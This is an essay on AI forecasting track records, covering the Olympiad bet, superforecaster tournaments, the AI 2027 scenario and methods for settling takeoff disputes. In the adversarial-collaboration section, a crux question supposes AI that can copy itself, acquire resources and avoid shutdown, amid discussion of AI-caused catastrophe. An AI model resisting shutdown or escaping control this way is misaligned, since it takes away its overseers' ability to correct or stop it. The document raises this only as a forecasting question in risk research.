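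OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both men equally and had no other evidence should shift from 50:50 to 67:33 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the shift would have been only to about 52:48 in Christiano's favour, because both had expected that result. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

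The bet is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote that it mainly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He still said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, though by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem. The 2025 systems solved five of the six problems, but not the one that counted as the hardest under his rules. He had put the chance of an AI solving that problem at 4%.

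People could also make a high forecast without accepting Yudkowsky's theory. One commenter on the bet gave 30% on intuition alone, and another reported pushing the price on a prediction market down from 58% to 40%. Forecasts of 30% and 40% would both have scored better than 16%, whatever the commenters thought about takeoff.

### The superforecasters' miss

A much larger test began in 2022, when 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

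| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Christiano lost his bet, but his 8% forecast for the Olympiad was still more than three times the superforecasters' figure, and Yudkowsky's forecast was seven times their figure.

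Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who generally expected fast progress would have been more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

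Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend line. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result only modestly supports extrapolating AI trends.

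### Later surveys

The institute has since started a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). So far the panel has also tended to underestimate progress. In April and May 2026 it forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By November the best 80% horizon was probably about four to eight hours.

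The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at that success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the top of the November range is right, AI systems have almost reached it.

The panel's forecast for mathematics was further off. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help with a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. An AI system had produced a computer-checked proof of one by September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

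Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI-related careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
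| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

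The first two forecasts were easier than the starting scores suggest, because OpenAI's o3 raised those scores to 24% and 71.7% while people were still answering. The starting revenue figure was also out of date, but the forecast would have been too low even with the correct one. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple.

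People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but differ by decades on when AI will replace human workers, because they disagree about how much the tests matter.

In a public disagreement in October 2025, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one to two years (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*). By July 2026 the institute found that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgement that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Cowen's short forecast did far better than Silver's, even though Cowen is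 one of the best-known people who expect a slow takeoff.

### Cotra's forecast and its correction

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, but Cotra's forecast for 2026 proved wrong within weeks. Made on 14 January, it gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, as Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, so the median allowed for some acceleration.

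Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The error range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On 5 March, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed instead that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

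Faisal reports a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, for November. At the current pace, it would reach only about 52 hours by the end of December. The January median was too low, but the outcome is near the top of Cotra's range, and the March correction probably went too far. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. Colleagues thought this was a little high in January, and Cotra considered it about right again in March. Nothing published by early December suggests that full automation has happened.

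### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, describes AI year by year up to 2026. It came out more than a year before ChatGPT and includes people talking to chatbots, companies spending heavily on huge training runs and the United States restricting chip exports to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed.

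Some of its dates were too late. The scenario dated the export restrictions to 2024 and AI mastering the negotiation game Diplomacy to 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted far more damage from AI propaganda than has occurred. Second Thoughts quotes a recent admission by one of the AI 2027 authors that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

The scenario gave no probabilities, so nobody can score it the way they can score the Olympiad bet. It is still a better record than most, because its claims were specific and made long before the events. Williams cites it as a reason to think that people who expect superintelligence soon have a better record of forecasting capabilities than many of their critics.

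Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Its co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on RAND's forecasting platform. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are highly uncertain and hope the story will "rhyme with reality". The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents start as unreliable assistants in 2025 and automate much of its programming in 2026. In 2027 the agents take over the remaining programming, then the research, and become superintelligent before the year ends.

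AI Futures Project has graded the scenario twice, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All outcomes in the following table except the last come from those reviews.

| Claim | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Agents that can order food or manage a budget appear in mid-2025, but few people use them | Much as described | On time |
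| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on the ECI | About right |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months late |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score is 85% in mid-2025 | 74.5% | Late |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months ahead | Wrong |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it | Late or wrong |
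| 80% time horizon is about three working weeks at the end of 2026 | Roughly four to eight hours in November | Late |

In February the project found the time horizon on schedule, at 1.04 times the pace of a curve that matched the scenario. That curve bends sharply upward during 2026, and the real horizon quickly fell behind it. Three working weeks, or 120 hours, is 15 to 30 times the November estimate, and AI would need another 14 to 18 months to reach it at the current doubling time.

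In February the project concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it raised this to roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from the August review leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the clear miss on SWE-bench. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The February review gives 58–66% when each category counts equally and 75–84% when each forecast counts equally, because the second method gives more weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen forecasts.

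The scenario's most important early claim is that AI will be multiplying the pace of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026. Both reviews found progress well behind this, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has since implied an AI contribution of about 1.8-fold. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR measured against a period when AI was already helping a little, and only on well-specified tasks. But the claim may still turn out to be close to schedule.

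The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland's median for superhuman coders was 2030, while the scenario has them arriving in March 2027. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected them to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If events run behind the scenario, that therefore doesn't mean its authors' own forecasts were too early. The dates it gives for a takeoff also haven't arrived yet.

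### Forecasts of a plateau

Forecasts of a slowdown are harder to grade, because few name a date and hardly any give a probability. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 by someone who expects human-level AI soon, contains one of the clearer ones. It noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of computing budgets.

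| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | No date | Test scores kept rising |
| Press reports, November 2024: scaling has hit a wall | At once | Right about OpenAI's pretraining, wrong about ability |
| Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026: the S-curve in time horizons turned in June 2025 | Already past | Wrong within months |
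| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026: growth in horizons will slow | 2026 or 2027 | Still tenfold a year in November |

None of these forecasts of slower progress in ability has come true yet, though the last has another year to run, and Ge and colleagues presented theirs only as a possibility.

Failed forecasts of a plateau are only weak evidence against a future one. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance each year that a lasting slowdown will begin, and another gives 5%. The first estimate implies a 41% chance of four years without a slowdown, and the second implies 81%. Four years of uninterrupted progress favour the second person by a factor of two, as much as the Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky. That progress has refuted anyone who was certain in 2022 that it would stop within a year or two, but it only slightly reduces the credibility of someone who thought it might stop at any time.

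### Forecasts that ran too fast

The boldest claims have come from people who build AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent forecasts, of which five had resolved by September 2026. The Olympiad gold was the only hit. The four misses were:

- **Geoffrey Hinton**, a pioneer of deep learning, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
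- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- **Elon Musk** expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Sam Altman** expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Three of the four forecasts are about work. Hinton's is the most instructive because software learned to read many scans well, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans.

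Some of these forecasts were late rather than baseless. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's own code in September, so within that one company Amodei's forecast was at most nine months late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern among company leaders over 18 months. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did so somewhat.

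Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would reach human level by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of the essay's eight main forecasts as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The eighth, that freely downloadable models would fall away, was a clear miss.

The record on economic effects is mixed, since even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by half. Customers can buy AI faster than they can reorganise work around it, so revenue can exceed forecasts while the effects on jobs and national productivity fall short.

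### How much a track record can show

Superforecasters gave too little probability to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, and the experts did better on each. The same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss every time. Multiplying the ratios in that table would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but only if the four results were independent. The true factor may be nearer the two to four that a single question gives.

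Forecasting track records also depend on which predictions people choose to make and which ones others remember. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is famous because it held up, while few people now look up the scenarios from that year that didn't. AI Forecast Ledger picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its one hit in five is weak evidence of how often AI companies' leaders are right. Tournaments avoid much of this problem by asking everyone the same questions.

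Forecasters' accuracy over a few years hasn't been a guide to whose longer-term forecasts to trust. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Most of the resolved questions tested whether people could judge the pace of a trend driven by human researchers. A takeoff depends on whether progress speeds up once AI does the research, and no resolved question has tested that.

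The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

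## How can people who read the trend differently settle it?

People who read the trend differently can seldom settle the whole dispute at once, but they can break it into smaller questions that will have answers. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Agree on what the disputed words mean.
2. Find a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute.
3. Work out where the two views predict different things soon.
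4. Write resolution criteria, the rules that will decide whether a prediction came true.
5. State probabilities.
6. Score them when the answers come in.
7. Update.

Two readers of the 2026 data might disagree about whether AI is driving the recent speed-up, with one putting the probability at 30% and the other at 70%.

### Agreeing on the words

People can disagree about whether "AI is driving the speed-up" because they mean different things by "speed-up" and "driving". In 2026 the trend in OpenAI's loss bent sharply, the trend in Anthropic's bent a little, and the ECI trend didn't bend. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. That is enough if "driving" means causing more than half of it, but someone who takes the word to mean a self-sustaining loop could accept METR's figure and still reject the claim.

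The two readers might agree to word the claim as "AI assistance caused more than half of the increase in how fast Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks." They may then find that they disagree less, or that they had been discussing different things.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people can agree on a definition in minutes and can often look up a fact. A causal premise, such as the claim that better coding agents speed up research, may take years to test. Forecasts won't settle a moral premise about how much risk is acceptable.

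### Finding the crux

Williams divides belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims. Suppose two people give them these probabilities, each time assuming that the claims above it are true:

| Claim | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI | 70% | 70% |
| This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people | 70% | 70% |
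| Those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards | 70% | 20% |
| All three | 34% | 10% |

These two agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how fast the rest of the world will change, so arguing about benchmarks wouldn't settle their dispute.

Better measurements don't help if people disagree about what the measurements imply. METR (2025) found this problem with tests of AI's ability to do AI research. Some experts thought automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be that large. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a pilot study to find out where experts disagreed most.

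### An experiment in finding cruxes

The institute had already made a more ambitious attempt in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Such a catastrophe is different from a takeoff, but the groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people.

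Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, had recommended. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and a few for longer study.

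| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had begun to take notice.

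Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found one exception: the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

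### Which questions divided them

For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how that answer would change their forecast of a catastrophe. The researchers then calculated how much the answer should narrow or widen the disagreement between each sceptic and each concerned participant. The table gives median probabilities and the effect on a typical pair.

| Question, for 2030 unless stated | Sceptics | Concerned | Expected effect on the disagreement |
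|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | Narrows by about 5% |
| The computing power needed for a record result falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | Narrows by about 1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | Almost none |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | Almost none |
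| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% | Widens by about 5% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 20% | Widens by about 10% |

People differed by 70 percentage points on the question about required testing, but it was not a crux, because the answer would have changed hardly anyone's mind about catastrophe.

Even the best crux would not have brought the groups close to agreement. In a typical pair, the sceptic and the concerned participant were 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities by 2030, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. If they didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. Both thought the second outcome was more likely, so on average they could expect to end up about one point closer.

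The growth question is the closest to a takeoff, since 15% a year is not far below the 19% in Christiano's "slow" case. The most receptive sceptic gave such growth an 11.2% chance, and the least receptive concerned participant gave it a 15% chance. The 22 participants also disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign of how dangerous such AI might become.

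Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For sceptics, that meant superforecasters becoming worried, and for the concerned group, safety researchers becoming less worried. This can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not have changed their forecast at all.

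### Why near-term answers settle so little

This is partly arithmetic, because a person's probability today is already an average of the probabilities they might hold after learning the answer to a question. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't think there is more than a 10% chance that the answer will raise that figure to 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Very confident people therefore can't expect the answer to any single question to change their estimate much.

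The other difficulty is the long wait between 2030 and 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems.

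The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI in that time, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the centuries. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, as in the dispute over takeoff.

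One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. The proofs of 2026 look like a clear "yes". By the participants' forecasts, that answer would leave the concerned group at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12% on the question in dispute, so even this surprising development should hardly affect their disagreement.

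The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most people would respond. The ranking of many questions could also be due to chance. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits. The dispute about AI research should be easier to settle, because a speed-up that feeds on itself would be visible within a few years.

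Even if experts fully agreed, a lot of uncertainty would remain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

### Writing questions that someone can resolve

A near-term question helps only if the two sides expect different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. AI soon did better than most of the panel had expected, but this doesn't help to choose between a steady trend and a takeoff, since a person who expected either could have predicted a higher score.

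A better question for the doubter and the believer would be whether METR will publish an estimate by 31 December 2027 that AI assistance caused more than half of a speed-up at a company other than Anthropic. The believer should think this more likely than the doubter does. The criteria also have to cover what happens if METR publishes no such estimate. If that counts as "no", the question partly tests whether companies will give METR access.

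The measures themselves can also change. METR replaced many of its tasks in 2026, and Epoch AI's scores can shift by a point or two after publication. A question about "the highest ECI score" therefore needs to specify a date and a version of the index.

Even professional forecasters make mistakes in wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the other panellists to call it rapid.

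titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many respondents probably misunderstood the long question too. The institute corrected its report but said that the main findings still held. It had chosen the wording because it wanted a question that it could score, and nobody can objectively score "rapid progress". titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each kind of progress and adding separate questions that can be scored.

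Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, offer ready-made questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that they cover only a small range of topics and that people game their resolution criteria. AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, may be more useful. Consulting a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but two people who disagree can now get an outside forecast cheaply on any question they write. Finding the crux of a disagreement depends on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and it is less clear how good AI is at those.

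### Scoring the answers

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

If the event happens, the believer's 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the doubter's 30% forecast scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the scores are reversed. The next table shows the believer's expected score for stating other probabilities while believing 70%.

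| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The believer gets the best expected score by reporting their honest probability, and exaggeration worsens the score as much as excessive caution does. If errors weren't squared, the believer would do best by claiming 100%, with an expected score of 0.30 instead of 0.42 for the honest answer (lower is better).

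The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Their logarithmic scores are much further apart, at 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score suits disputes about takeoff better, because some people give a takeoff a very low probability. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for a similar reason.

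The result of one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the believer gives every event a 70% chance, the doubter gives it 30%, and the believer is right. After ten independent questions, the believer has an 85% chance of being ahead, a 10% chance of being tied and a 5% chance of being behind. Questions about AI are seldom independent, so it takes more than ten to get the same amount of evidence.

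### The limits of bets

A bet forces people to write clear conditions, and losing one is harder to explain away than a bad forecasting score. But a bet reveals less about what people believe than their stated probabilities do. An even-money bet between people at 30% and 70% looks the same as one between people at 49% and 51%. People who disagree about what caused a speed-up also can't bet on it directly unless they trust someone to judge it. They can bet on METR's next estimate instead, but that estimate might be wrong.

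A further problem with betting on a takeoff is that a believer who wins might collect only when money has lost its value or nobody is alive to spend it. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, a sceptic who gives a takeoff within four years a 10% chance could pay a believer $1,000 now, and the believer would pay back a larger sum if there is no takeoff by then.

The sceptic's $1,000 would grow to $1,216 over four years in safe savings at 5% a year, so the repayment must be at least $1,351 to make up for the 10% risk of getting nothing. The believer could borrow from a bank instead. At 10% interest, they would owe $1,464, which won't bother a believer who expects a takeoff to make money worthless. Any repayment between $1,351 and $1,464 suits both of them. If the bank charges only 7%, the believer would owe it $1,311, which is less than the sceptic needs, so no bet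 is possible however strongly they disagree.

Bets are even less informative when the stakes are small. Losing $100 hurts an expert much less than admitting that the theory behind their career is wrong, and some people would pay that much for the attention a public bet brings.

### Updating, and why the gap may not close

Suppose a company with strong coding agents and no history of failed training runs publishes a loss curve that bends sharply in 2026. Both readers agree that the bend was three times as likely if AI is driving the speed-up as if it isn't.

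To update, each person converts their probability into odds and multiplies the odds by three. The doubter's 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 7, or 56%. The believer's 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which become 21 to 3, or 88%. Then a second result arrives that is also three times as likely if AI is responsible.

| | Doubter | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
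| After the first result | 56% | 88% | 31 points |
| After the second result | 79% | 95% | 16 points |

Two pieces of evidence have more than halved the gap between the two readers, and both now think AI is probably driving the speed-up. Real disputes rarely narrow this much, because people also disagree about how likely each result was under each explanation.

The doubter may suspect, for instance, that companies publish their loss curves mainly when the curves look impressive. Suppose the doubter agrees that an honest process would have a 60% chance of producing a curve like this if AI is responsible and a 20% chance if it isn't, but also thinks there is a 50% chance that the public would have seen such a curve whatever the cause. The probabilities then become 80% and 60%, so the result is only 1.33 times as likely if AI is responsible.

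| | Doubter, at 1.33 | Believer, at 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| After the first result | 36% | 88% | 51 points |
| After the second result | 43% | 95% | 52 points |

Both readers updated in the same direction, and correctly given their own assumptions, but they now disagree more than before. The second result may deserve less weight than the first if both come from the same company.

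The dispute over OpenAI's loss curve is of this kind. gw accepts that the curve bends but thinks OpenAI's recovery from failed training runs predicts the bend just as well as AI assistance does. Anyone who agrees with gw can't use the bend to choose between the two explanations. People could reduce such disputes by writing down how likely they think each result is before they see it. dprkay did something similar by stating a prior expectation before drawing new trend lines on METR's chart of Anthropic's progress. One of dprkay's redrawn charts has no trend line, so that readers can judge the points for themselves.

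People also have to update how much they trust each forecaster, and they should do this separately for each subject. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up much better than its political and cultural ones. If someone correctly predicts test scores, that is a reason to trust their next prediction about test scores, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about economic growth or what governments will do.

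### What to watch over the next two years

The indicators below should help separate the four positions between mid-2027 and late 2028. The thresholds extend figures from late 2026, and none of the four camps has agreed to them. Before use, they would need to be adjusted until each camp accepts its own column. The plateau column counts only if companies keep investing.

| Indicator | Discontinuous takeoff | Fast continuous takeoff | Steady trend | Plateau |
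|---|---|---|---|---|
| First released OpenAI model with a loss of 0.70 on the company's current test | No firm date | By about April 2027 | Between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Not before 2029 |
| Length of real research task that OpenAI's agents finish half the time, October 2027 | About 12 hours, unless the jump has come | Over 25 hours | About 12 hours | Under 5 hours |
| Best 50% time horizon, November 2027 | About 400 hours, unless the jump has come | Over 1,000 hours | About 400 hours | Under 100 hours |
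| Highest ECI score, December 2027 | About 184, unless one model lands 28 points or more above the trend | Above 192 | About 184 | Below 175 |
| How much AI multiplies the pace of research at a leading company, late 2028 | Little change, then above 10 within months | Above 4 and rising | 2 to 3 | Below 2 |

The discontinuous view is the hardest to test, because most of its predictions match those of the steady-trend view until the jump. Two years without a jump would therefore be only weak evidence against it. People who hold this view could make it easier to test by naming an ability they expect AI to gain shortly before the jump.

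The table leaves out national productivity because all four positions are compatible with fairly ordinary figures until 2028. The last row may matter most for a takeoff. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also plans to watch how much of the work of developing new models AI does in 2027, and whether people get better at monitoring these systems.

### Evidence that only the companies have

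Outsiders can track the time horizon and the ECI by testing released models. Only the companies know the other three indicators: the losses of their base models, how often agents succeed at real research tasks and how much faster their projects go. They also hold the training records that would help explain the 2026 speed-up, and only they know what their unreleased models can do.

As Kaplan says, companies rarely share such data. OpenAI's post in November gave losses for 13 models, according to Cotra and Denain. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI and remarking that it had shared more than Anthropic. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days after OpenAI's. One company's openness may therefore put pressure on others to share, but two releases are too few to establish a pattern.

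Companies could also help settle disputes without publishing sensitive details. An outside evaluator with access to a company's records could answer a question both sides had written beforehand, such as whether AI assistance more than doubled the pace of the company's research in 2027. The public would learn only "yes" or "no". Both sides would have to trust the evaluator, and the company would have to agree to the question before it knew the answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to this, but Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking most of the reasoning.

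### How much the starting point matters

People who have the same data and agree on what it implies can still disagree because they started from different probabilities. Williams begins the case for scepticism with these starting probabilities. Believers in imminent superintelligence predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Events like that almost never happen, so Williams thinks people should start with a low probability and ask for very strong evidence.

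Suppose one person starts out thinking a transformation has a 1% chance of happening and another thinks it has a 20% chance. Both agree that the evidence is ten times as likely if a transformation is coming as if it isn't. The first person should then move to 9% and the second to 71%, so they still disagree about whether a transformation is likely, even though they read the evidence the same way. To get from 1% to 50%, the first person would need evidence that is almost a hundred times as likely if a transformation is coming as if it isn't.

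The starting point is hard to justify because people can appeal to different parts of history. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to many large mammals after humans spread across the continents. A forecaster could also start from Hanson's growth eras, in which farming and industry each multiplied the rate of growth.

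Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who bears the burden of proof. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on long theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics can simply say that nothing like it has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a good reason to start by giving such a break a low probability, but it can't justify keeping the probability low as specific predictions come true.

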